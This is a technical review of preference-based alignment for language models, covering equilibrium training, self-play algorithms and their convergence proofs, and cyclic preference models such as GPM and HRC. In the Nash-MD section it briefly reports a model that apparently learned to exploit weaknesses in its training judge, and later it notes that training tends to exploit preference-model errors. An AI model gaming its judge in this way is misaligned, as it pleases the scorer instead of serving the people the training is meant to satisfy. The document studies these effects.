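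Reward-based training can do much worse with a KL limit if nearly all the training comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never writes. Suppose this response is C, and the policy can effectively choose only between A and B. Let k be 10. One user in 5,000 gives B a utility of 1 and the other two responses 0. Everyone else gives A 0.1, B 0 and C 1. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the few users who prefer B. If C is common enough in the data, B gets the higher score, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. Equilibrium training compares A and B directly and chooses A.

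This example relies on a huge mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the reference policy produces the training responses. The bounds all describe worst cases, so they don't predict the size of the loss in practice. They also assume that one person's utility of 1 is worth the same as another's, and that the same k applies to everyone.

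The bounds also compare the trained policy only with others that treat every user alike. If half of users want one response and half want another, any such policy satisfies people half the time on average, while one whose response depends on who is asking can satisfy everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends equilibrium training to learn one policy that takes account of which groups a user belongs to, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, the method guarantees a distortion of at most D(k) within every group, and close to 1 in a group whose members share a favourite that the KL limit allows.

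They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person, derived from that person's ratings, and used held-back ratings to measure satisfaction. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.28 for ordinary equilibrium training and 1.08 for their method. Four coffees are very different from open-ended text, but in this test even the worst-served group lost much less under ordinary equilibrium training than the worst-case bounds allow for large k, and knowing people's groups removed most of that loss.

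## How does self-play find the equilibrium?

Equilibrium training looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A language model can write too many different responses to calculate this policy directly from their win rates, so developers use *self-play*. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. If one response beats all the others, the policy ends up writing it every time, as long as the training steps are small enough. If preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep shifting from one response to the next without settling.

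### Going round the cycle

*Multiplicative weights*, a standard learning rule, shows the problem. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every response y by a factor that grows with y's win rate against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z.

Here η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. Its minimax winner writes A, B and C 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, with a large step size of 5 to make the movement visible, the rule gives:

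| Step | A | B | C | Response that beats the policy most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | C, 57% of the time |
| 3 | 6% | 53% | 41% | B, 57% |
| 7 | 17% | 80% | 3% | A, 65% |
| 9 | 55% | 43% | 2% | C, 64% |
| 11 | 80% | 10% | 9% | C, 80% |
| 13 | 21% | 2% | 76% | B, 61% |

C does best at first because it beats A by the widest margin. Once C is common, B does well against it. Once B is common, A does well, and then C does well again. Each step improves the policy against its current self, but after a full cycle the policy is further from the equilibrium than when it started. With smaller steps, the policy circles more slowly and drifts outwards less, but it still doesn't converge.

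The average of the policies is much harder to beat. Over steps 0 to 12, its probabilities are 32%, 48% and 21%, and no response beats it more than 53.2% of the time.

### One player instead of two

Game theorists have long known that players' average policies can converge even when their current policies don't. A learning rule has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average result becomes at least as good as the best fixed choice would have achieved. If two players with opposing interests both use such a rule, their average policies approach an equilibrium. For language models, this would mean training two large networks against each other, which takes a lot of memory and is often unstable.

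Swamy and colleagues prove that their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), needs to train only one network. Suppose two players start with the same policy. Swapping two responses turns a win rate of 70% into one of 30%, so both players face the same problem of finding responses that beat the policy they currently share. If they also use the same learning rule, they make the same update at every step, so their policies stay identical and there is no need to train the second player.

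The proof that the average policy converges under multiplicative weights is short. Let w_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − ½, the amount by which y's win rate against the policy π_t at step t exceeds one half, and let S(y) be the sum of w_t(y) over T steps.

1. Using w_t in place of the win rate doesn't change the update, because subtracting the same ½ from every win rate only changes Z. With n equally likely responses at the start, y's final probability is exp(η S(y)) / n, divided by all the values of Z.
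2. A probability can't exceed one, so η S(y) is at most ln n plus the sum of the logarithms of Z.
3. Each Z is the average of exp(η w_t(y)) over responses from the current policy. The policy ties with itself, so the average of w_t is zero. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives ln Z ≤ η²/8.
4. Therefore S(y)/T ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

S(y)/T is the amount by which y's win rate against the average policy exceeds one half. With the best choice of η, this excess is at most √(ln n/(2T)). After 10,000 steps, no response beats the average policy more than 50.7% of the time if there are three responses, or 52.6% if there are a million. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

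Swamy and colleagues prove that with any no-regret rule, the average policy approaches the minimax winner as fast as the rule's average regret shrinks. They also prove a faster rate, roughly 1/T instead of 1/√T, when one option beats every other by at least some margin and no two of the others differ by more than that margin.

The faster rate requires more than a reward function that explains the preferences, although the paper presents that as sufficient. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the best option, but B's margin over C is larger than A's over B, so the theorem doesn't apply.

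### SPO as an algorithm

For a language model, one round of SPO has four steps:

1. Pick a prompt and have the current policy write k responses to it, where k is at least two.
2. Ask the judge to compare every pair.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its average result against the other k − 1.
4. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-reward responses more likely.

With four responses, the judge makes six comparisons, and a response that beats two of the other three has a win rate of 2/3. This win rate replaces the reward model's score. It is still one number per response, but it changes as the policy changes, which lets SPO handle cycles. If C becomes common, responses that beat C have higher win rates.

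The judge can be a person or a model. People can't answer instantly, so Swamy and colleagues suggest freezing the policy while collecting a batch of comparisons. Their guarantee still holds if the batch size grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds.

The theorem is about the average of all the policies, but the practical algorithm returns the single policy that does best on validation data. In the table above, no single policy after the first few steps is close to the equilibrium.

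### SPO's experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simple choices and simulated robots, but not on language models. They compared it with a method that fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and keeps updating it with new comparisons during training. This is a stronger baseline than the usual method, which fits the reward model only once.

The first experiment had three options and three groups of judges. Each group had a preference about only one pair of options, but the combined preferences formed a cycle. For various group sizes, SPO's choices, averaged over 50 million training steps, almost exactly matched the minimax winner. The reward-model method usually ended up choosing one option every time. Updating its reward model less often made it settle on an arbitrary option sooner, and updating it more often made training unstable.

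The second experiment used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that walks on a flat surface. The judge compared where two runs ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every direction lost to some other direction. The judge also preferred runs that ended further from the centre, up to a distance of 10. By symmetry, the minimax winner should choose all directions equally often.

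During training, the robot's final position moved repeatedly around a circle with a radius of about 10. This is the same circling as in the numerical example, but in a task with a continuous range of options. At any one time the robot favoured a particular direction, and it covered all directions equally only on average over training, as the theorem would suggest.

The other experiments had no cycles. When the judge always preferred the run with the higher true reward, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward-model method. SPO used 1 million comparisons and the reward-model method used 2.5 million, although Swamy and colleagues hadn't tried to minimise the number for either method.

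When some of the judge's verdicts were reversed at random, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so random errors partly cancel out, whereas SPO uses each verdict directly. Human labels for language models are noisy, which is one reason to train a pairwise preference model first instead of using raw verdicts.

In the last experiment, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while staying under a limit in the final quarter of the run. SPO learned to do this, and the reward-model method often failed. But that reward model scored each moment of a run separately, so its scores could not depend on whether the final quarter had begun. A reward model for text takes the whole response as input and could learn such a rule. The result is therefore weak evidence about reward models for language.

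### Why the last policy matters

The average policy is awkward to use because, after 10,000 training steps, a developer would have to keep 10,000 versions of the model and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' weights would leave only one model to store, but it doesn't give the average policy, because a network's probabilities aren't a linear function of its weights.

Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with *last-iterate convergence*, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues note that SPO can have this property if its learning rule is *optimistic*, meaning that each update uses a prediction of the opponent's next move. Most later work instead uses a KL penalty, which developers usually want anyway.

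A penalty with weight β pulls the policy back towards the reference policy at every step:

ln π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) ln π_t(y) + ηβ ln π_ref(y) + η P(y ≻ π_t) + constant.

In the numerical example, with the same step size, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the probabilities after 13 steps are 24%, 43% and 34%. The equilibrium with this penalty is 22%, 44% and 34%, so the policy has nearly reached it. With β = 0.01, the penalty is too weak to stop the policy from circling at this step size.

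Munos and colleagues report that Shani and colleagues proved in 2024 that this rule converges. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. A language model gives some texts almost no probability, so the guaranteed speed could be extremely slow.

### Nash-MD: a softened opponent

Munos and colleagues avoid this dependence with a small change. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a *geometric mixture* of the current policy and the reference policy:

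π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the current policy writes three responses 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the reference policy is uniform and ηβ is one half, the mixture writes them 59%, 21% and 21% of the time. The new policy is then

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_mix)).

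The only difference from the previous rule is that responses earn their reward by beating the mixture instead of the current policy.

The step size shrinks during training. At step t, counting from zero, the reference policy's exponent in the mixture, ηβ, is 2/(t + 2). The first opponent is therefore the reference policy itself. The exponent falls to 2/3 at the next step and 1/2 at the one after, and the opponent gradually approaches the current policy.

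Writing τ for the penalty weight β, Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)),

where π* is the equilibrium with the penalty. The proof follows the distance from the current policy to π* through one step. Mixing in the reference policy multiplies the distance by 1 − ητ, apart from some penalty terms. The reward part of the update adds at most 2η², plus a term that compares π* with the mixture. Together with the penalty terms, this last term can't be positive, because π* is an equilibrium and the mixture can't beat it once penalties count. So

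new distance ≤ (1 − ητ) × old distance + 2η².

With a fixed step size, the distance may stop shrinking at around 2η/τ, which is why the step size has to fall.

At τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), so it takes about 80,000 steps to guarantee a distance of 0.01 or less. At that distance, the probability of any set of responses is within about 7 percentage points of its equilibrium value. In the three-response example, the uniform policy starts at a distance of only 0.04. The bound stays above 0.04 for about the first 20,000 steps, so until then it doesn't guarantee that training has brought the policy any closer to the equilibrium.

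The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, so it is more useful when there are many. The starting distance can't exceed 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1, because otherwise a player could gain by switching to the reference policy. The bound falls below 5 after 160 steps.

### From the theorem to a language model

Nobody can calculate the geometric mixture over all complete responses. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Munos and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities for each next token instead. The result differs from the exact mixture because the scaling at each token depends on the text so far. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which also replaces the exact update with ordinary gradient steps and uses a fixed share of the reference policy, chosen separately from the penalty.

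Setting the reference policy's share to 0 gives plain self-play, while setting it to 1 trains the policy against the fixed reference policy, as IPO does if the reference policy produced its data. Another variant, Nash-EMA, uses an opponent whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights, with recent versions counting most.

Their experiment, from 2023, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained each model for 10,000 steps, with a penalty weight of 0.008 for the self-play methods and 0.05 for the reward-based baseline. A larger model, PaLM 2, then compared the summaries:

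| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the reward-based baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 14.8% |

Each figure comes from 2,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The clearest finding is that training against the reference policy alone works badly. The model trained this way won only 94.3% of its comparisons with the reference policy, while the reward-based baseline won 99.0%. Munos and colleagues suggest that the model trained against the reference policy had learned to exploit weaknesses in the smaller judge used for training.

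The evidence for a small share is weaker. The win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. These changes are larger than sampling error would explain, but they could reflect chance differences between training runs. The 59.8% is also the best result among several variants. Nash-EMA's four models had win rates of 32.0% to 51.0% against the baseline.

Munos and colleagues say they didn't aim to show that any method is superior, and they didn't try to find the best settings for each one. The baseline learned from a reward model and the others from a pairwise preference model, so a difference in the quality of these models could explain the results. With τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the theorem would guarantee only a distance of at most 12.5, from which we can learn almost nothing about the policy.

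Three of the 14 models tested form a cycle. One Nash-EMA model beat the baseline 51.0% of the time, the baseline beat plain self-play 51.1% of the time, and plain self-play beat the Nash-EMA model 51.2% of the time. All three leads are within the margin of error.

### Looking one step ahead

Plain self-play circles the equilibrium because each update responds to the current policy, and once the policy has moved, a different response does best. An *extragradient* method corrects for this by taking a trial step and measuring how often each response would beat the trial policy. It then uses those win rates to take the real step from the starting point.

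In the numerical example, with the same step size of 5 and no penalty, this turns the outward spiral into an inward one. After 13 steps, the policy writes A 27% of the time, B 48% and C 25%, close to the equilibrium of 25%, 50% and 25%.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, analyse this method with a KL penalty. They prove that if the step size is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses, then

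KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T × KL(π* ‖ π_0).

The distance therefore falls by the same percentage at every step, which mathematicians call *linear convergence*. Random errors in the win rates don't change this speed, but the guarantee stops improving at a level that depends on the size of the errors.

Linear convergence is eventually much faster than Nash-MD's 1/T rate, but the theorem limits the step size, which can make convergence slow. With three responses and β = 0.1, the largest permitted step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.4%, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 325 steps. With a million responses, it takes about 92 million steps. There are far more than a million possible texts, so Nash-MD has the better guarantee for any realistic amount of training. These are worst-case bounds, though, and the example above converged with a step size 35 times larger than the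 theorem allows.

EGPO can also approach the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. To do this, Zhou and colleagues use a uniform reference policy and a very weak penalty. The number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. For example, if ε = 0.02, no opponent wins more than 51% of the time. With the permitted step size, the number of steps also grows in proportion to n.

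Many earlier algorithms define each new policy as the solution of a smaller optimisation problem, which developers can solve only approximately. Zhou and colleagues show that each EGPO step is a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. The opponent, which is fixed in IPO, is the current policy in EGPO's trial step and the trial policy in its real step.

The exact match requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses. For text, nearly all of these would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled unusually random responses from the current policy in their language model experiments, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those experiments.

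### A second anchor

These theorems assume that each response has its own adjustable score. In a neural network, all the responses share the same weights, so making one more likely can also change the scores of the others. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies with shared weights in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

Plain self-play with a KL penalty provably converges if the penalty is strong enough. The required strength depends on how much the policy can change when its weights change. It is unclear whether self-play really needs this condition or whether a better proof could remove it, since a similar method doesn't need it when each response has its own score. In tests with weak penalties, however, the policy sometimes got worse during training.

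Their remedy is the *proximal point method*, which adds a second, temporary penalty. It works in rounds:

1. Save a copy of the current policy as a second anchor.
2. Use self-play to solve a game that penalises distance from both the reference policy and the saved copy.
3. Replace the saved copy with the result, and repeat.

The second penalty makes each round's game easier to solve. It doesn't change the final answer, because once the policy stops changing, it matches the saved copy and the penalty is zero.

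If the second penalty has weight β/η, then after k rounds the distance to the equilibrium is at most (1 + η/2)^(−k) times the starting distance, plus an error from solving each game imperfectly. A heavier second penalty makes each game easier to solve but reduces the distance less per round. A hundredfold reduction takes about 94 rounds if the weight is 10β and about 11 if it is β.

Tiapkin and colleagues also count the comparisons needed. With a single prompt, the number grows as 1/ε², where ε is now the amount by which the penalised policy falls short of equilibrium, so halving ε takes four times as many comparisons. With many prompts, the number grows as 1/ε⁴ in general, so halving ε takes 16 times as many. So many comparisons are needed partly because the best response changes during training, and the theory requires larger and larger batches to keep random errors from building up.

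The guarantees still need an assumption that large networks may not satisfy. Roughly, whenever the policy is far from the best response to itself, there must be a clear direction in which changing its weights improves it. This assumption keeps training from getting stuck at a poor policy.

### Equilibrium without a penalty

A penalty makes convergence easier, but it changes the equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the current policy converges linearly without a penalty.

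They use *optimistic multiplicative weights*. Like the extragradient method, it looks ahead, but it guesses the next win rates from the last two steps instead of measuring them against a trial policy. If a response's win rate has just risen from 50% to 55%, the rule acts as if it were now 60%. In general, it replaces the current win rate in the update with

2 × current win rate − previous win rate.

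After an initial period in which the policy may still oscillate, its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. Earlier work had proved this only for games with a single equilibrium, and with bounds that grew exponentially as the equilibrium probability of the least likely response fell. The new bounds are better but still allow very slow convergence. If that probability is 1% instead of 10% and nothing else changes, the guaranteed rate is about 1,000 times slower, and the initial period can be about a million times longer.

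The theorem also requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response a positive probability. Chen and colleagues call this assumption natural, and it holds for a simple cycle of three. But it fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner and no ties, because the equilibrium then gives that response all the probability. It also fails if any response loses to all the others, as gibberish normally would. In the earlier example of four responses in a cycle, the equilibrium gives one of them zero probability, so the theorem doesn't apply.

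Without such a condition, the current policy can take a very long time to settle. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues about a broad class of algorithms that includes optimistic multiplicative weights. The proof shows that no single bound on these algorithms' convergence speed holds for all games, even when each player has only two options.

### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, n is the number of responses, T is the number of steps, and "original" means the equilibrium without a penalty.

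| Method | What converges | Which equilibrium | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO with multiplicative weights | Average of all policies | Original | Excess win rate falls as 1/√T | Step size suited to T |
| Nash-MD | Current policy | Penalised | Distance at most 8/(β²(T + 1)) | Shrinking step size, exact win rates |
| EGPO | Current policy | Penalised | Distance falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ per step | Step size at most about 1/(2n) |
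| EGPO with a very weak penalty | Current policy | Original | About 1/(ηε) steps to reach ε | As above, plus a uniform reference policy and exact win rates |
| Self-play on shared weights | Current policy | Penalised | Shortfall falls by a fixed factor per step with exact gradients | Strong enough penalty, no poor policies to get stuck at |
| Proximal point | Current policy | Penalised | Distance falls by a factor of 1 + η/2 per round | Accurate solution of each round's game |
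| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Current policy | Original | Distance falls by a fixed factor per step after an initial period | An equilibrium that uses every response |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a step of EGPO measures win rates against two policies and a round of the proximal point method contains many steps of self-play. SPO's rate looks the slowest, but it needs no penalty and depends on n only through its logarithm. However, it applies to a policy that developers can't easily use.

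Tiapkin and colleagues compared several of these methods on an artificial game, using a neural network as the policy and random preferences that no Bradley-Terry model could fit. They used a practical version of their own method, *Nash Prox*, in which the second anchor is a moving average of the policy's past weights. Over 25 runs, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. Every other method they tried got worse at some points during training, including EGPO, even though it looks ahead and converges linearly in theory.

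## How is a general preference oracle modelled and learned from data?

Self-play requires the probability that a judge prefers one response to another, which developers have to estimate from labelled comparisons. Each label records only which of two responses one judge picked.

### Two responses at a time, or one vector each

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which one a judge will pick. Ye and colleagues train a language model to make this prediction by generating text. The input contains the prompt and the two responses, labelled A and B, and the model's probability of answering "A" is used as P(A ≻ B).

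Such a model can represent any cycle, but it takes a lot of compute to run. Comparing K responses with each other takes K(K − 1)/2 runs of the network, while a reward model needs only K. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 runs instead of 100. The prediction also depends on which response comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces this bias, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the predictions remain highly asymmetric, so P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) don't add up to one. Averaging the predictions for both orders fixes this but doubles the number of runs.

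Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise, the *General Preference Model* (GPM), which gives each response a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), then

P(A ≻ B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

The product in the bracket is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping A and B changes its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. The formula is the same as in Bertrand and colleagues' disc rating, but here a network computes the two numbers from the text, so it can handle new responses. If the second number is the same constant c for every response, the formula becomes σ(c(a₁ − b₁)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. With more dimensions, GPM adds up one such product for each pair of coordinates, and the network computes a weight for each product from the prompt. Comparing K responses takes only K runs of the network, because multiplying the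 vectors needs almost no compute.

The bracket equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A is therefore favoured over B if B lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from A. If A, B and C have length 1 and lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B with probability σ(sin 120°) = σ(0.866), or 70.4%. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, because each is followed by the next 120 degrees anticlockwise. A weight of 3 would raise each probability to 93%.

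In a two-dimensional model, if three responses form a cycle, no fourth response, D, can beat all three. If D did, all three would lie within the 180 degrees anticlockwise of D. The one closest to D would then beat the other two, so there would be no cycle. By the same argument, no response can lose to all three. A two-dimensional model therefore can't represent a cycle among three good answers if it must also include a fourth answer that a majority considers worse than each of them.

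Four dimensions are enough to represent a cycle of any length and an item D that beats every member of it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that uses the first two coordinates for the cycle and sets them to zero for D. In the other two, all the members of the cycle share one position and D lies 90 degrees clockwise of it, so D beats them all.

Huang and colleagues also claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent a response D that beats every response in the cycle. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors, so it only shows that no D is possible with those particular vectors. With four or more dimensions, other vectors can produce the same preferences within the cycle and also allow such a D.

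Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can reproduce any table of finite log-odds among n responses if it has 2n dimensions. But the models they trained had only two to eight dimensions, and a prompt has far more possible responses than that. In practice, GPM can therefore represent some cycles but not every pattern of preferences.

### Learning the ranking and the cycles separately

Huang and colleagues' own model, the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model* (HRC), adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

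log-odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + skew-symmetric product of A's and B's vectors.

With two-dimensional vectors, this is Balduzzi and colleagues' multidimensional Elo, again with a network computing the numbers. The vectors have length 1, which limits the size of the product, so a response with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle. But Huang and colleagues also limit the scores to a fixed range, so a response can do this only if the range is wide enough for the scores to outweigh the product.

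One experiment compared GPM and HRC on artificial data made from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt had three responses chosen to form a cycle when a different quality decides each comparison, plus a fourth that beats all three. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%. HRC and a four-dimensional GPM both learned to recognise the best response first, reaching about 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

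The two parts of HRC don't cleanly separate the ranking from the cycles. The product is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero over all responses. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The part meant for cycles therefore contained some of the ranking, so its size doesn't measure how cyclic the preferences were.

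### Are the vector models more accurate?

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles made from UltraFeedback in a similar way. GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. They describe the Bradley-Terry results as no better than random guessing, but a single ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in each cycle right, or 66.7%. The test shows that GPM can learn cycles that researchers have built into the data.

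On ordinary comparisons, the benefit varies between studies. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, where each question has a better response and a worse one. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the best GPM averaged 82.3% and Bradley-Terry averaged 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%.

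Huang and colleagues trained the models again and used a harder test, RewardBench 2, in which most questions have one right response and three wrong ones. GPM's advantage almost disappeared:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

HRC's lead is also small compared with the effect of minor design choices. Letting the vectors have any length lowered one 8-billion-parameter HRC model from 71.0% to 70.0% and raised another from 70.7% to 71.3%. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's result on questions with several equally good answers, where the larger HRC model scored 74.5% and Bradley-Terry scored 73.5%. These percentages would match a set of 102 questions, on which HRC would have got one more right than Bradley-Terry.

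Training policies on these models gives no clearer sign that cycles matter. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with two self-play methods, using judges of two sizes. After three rounds, the policies trained with GPM had higher AlpacaEval win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four combinations of method and judge size, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. But their responses were also longer, and after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, their win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

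Huang and colleagues got their best policies by starting with the score and introducing the cyclic part gradually. Over three rounds, their formula multiplies the score by 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part by 0, 0.29 and 0.42. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, this schedule gave a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when both parts had full weight throughout and 38.7% when the schedule favoured the cyclic part. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to think the cyclic part was what helped.

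In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) keep GPM's products separate during training. For each of eight responses to a prompt, they average each product over the other seven responses, rescale the averages so that every product has the same spread, and then add them up. If one product starts to account for most of the variation, a controller reduces its weight and raises the KL penalty. The resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for standard reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The two methods differ in their preference model, rescaling and controller, so this comparison can't show that representing cycles helped. After rescaling, the total is no longer the log-odds of winning, so training doesn't aim for the equilibrium of the learned preferences.

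### Does a pairwise model win because of cycles?

Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting network on the same labels. Their accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, Bradley-Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| 2 billion, pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
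| 8 billion, Bradley-Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| 8 billion, pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The pairwise models did much better than the Bradley-Terry models on reasoning and about as well on everything else. Ye and colleagues had tuned the data and most of the settings for Bradley-Terry, so the pairwise models might do even better with settings tuned for them.

Cycles probably don't explain this gain. The reasoning questions are about mathematics and programming, where one response is correct and the other isn't, so a score of 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones would get every question right. If cycles did explain the gain, we would expect it to be largest where tastes conflict, as in chat, but there the two kinds of model were almost equal.

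A simpler explanation is that the pairwise model takes both responses as input. If two solutions are identical until the fifth line, it can focus on that line, whereas a reward model has to score each solution separately. The pairwise model also gives its answer by generating a single letter, which language models already do well, while a reward model needs a new output layer.

GPM provides a partial test of whether representing cycles helps, because it can represent them but never processes two responses together. Zhang and colleagues' results on reasoning are mixed. With 8 billion parameters, their best GPM scored 96.4% and Bradley-Terry 96.5%, so the ability to represent cycles didn't help. With 2 billion parameters, GPM scored 88.6% and Bradley-Terry 83.0%.

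### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Most self-play theory assumes the preferences are already known. Ye and colleagues ask how many comparisons are needed to learn them. They use the game with a KL penalty described earlier, in which the equilibrium policy's payoff is never less than ½. The *shortfall* of any other policy is ½ minus its lowest payoff against any opponent.

The obvious method is to fit a preference model and then solve the game as if the model were correct. But the model will be wrong about some rare pairs, and training tends to find and exploit those errors. Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm is therefore deliberately pessimistic:

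1. Start with N candidate preference functions, one of which is assumed to be correct. Find the candidate P̂ that makes the n labels most likely.
2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from P̂, added up over the n labelled pairs, come to at most ln(N/δ). Here δ is the accepted risk of failure.
3. For each policy, find the lowest payoff it could get against any opponent under any of the remaining candidates.
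4. Choose the policy for which this lowest payoff is highest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the chosen policy is at most

4 √(2C ln(N/δ) / n).

C is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest value that a certain ratio can take over all candidates and opponents. The numerator is the squared difference between the candidate's and P̂'s values for the equilibrium policy's win rate against the opponent. The denominator is the average squared difference between the candidate and P̂ on pairs like those in the data. C is small if the data contain enough comparisons between the kinds of response the equilibrium policy produces and those any opponent might produce.

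Suppose there are a million candidates, δ is 5% and C is 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 then takes about 215,000 comparisons. If C is 100, it takes 21.5 million.

Ye and colleagues argue that C is probably enormous for language models, because responses are long and small differences in the probability of each word multiply. They cite a training run in which the policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (72 billion) times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model, which means a typical response from one was about 10¹⁹⁸ times less likely under the other.

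These figures show that a fixed dataset will hardly ever contain the exact texts that a trained policy generates, but not how wrong a preference model will be about them. Two models can have a huge KL divergence because they word the same answer differently, and a good network may still predict preferences correctly for both versions. C depends on the network's errors, which Ye and colleagues didn't measure.

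### Collecting comparisons during training

Their second algorithm avoids the problem by collecting new comparisons as it goes along. It uses two policies. The *main agent* is the policy that developers want to keep, and the *enhancer* is an opponent chosen for what its matches will reveal. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit P̂ to all the comparisons so far, and make the main agent the equilibrium policy for P̂.
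2. Choose as enhancer the policy whose win rate against the main agent is most uncertain. Uncertainty here means how much some candidate disagrees with P̂ about this match, relative to how much it disagrees on the comparisons already collected.
3. Have both policies respond to a batch of prompts, and ask judges to compare their responses.

The main agent doesn't need to explore because the enhancer does. Comparisons against an uncertain opponent rule out some of the candidates, so the same uncertainty can't recur indefinitely. The *eluder coefficient*, d, limits the total possible surprise. After about 2d rounds, even the most uncertain opponent must have been fairly predictable in at least one round. The main agent from that round has a small shortfall with high probability.

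Ye and colleagues prove that T rounds are enough if T is at least 2d and each round has 18T ln(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons, where ε is the permitted shortfall. With d = 10, N = 1 million candidates, δ = 5% and ε = 0.05, this comes to 20 rounds and 59 million comparisons in total. The offline bound is lower only if C is less than about 270. The theorem doesn't show which round succeeds, so developers have to test the policies to find it.

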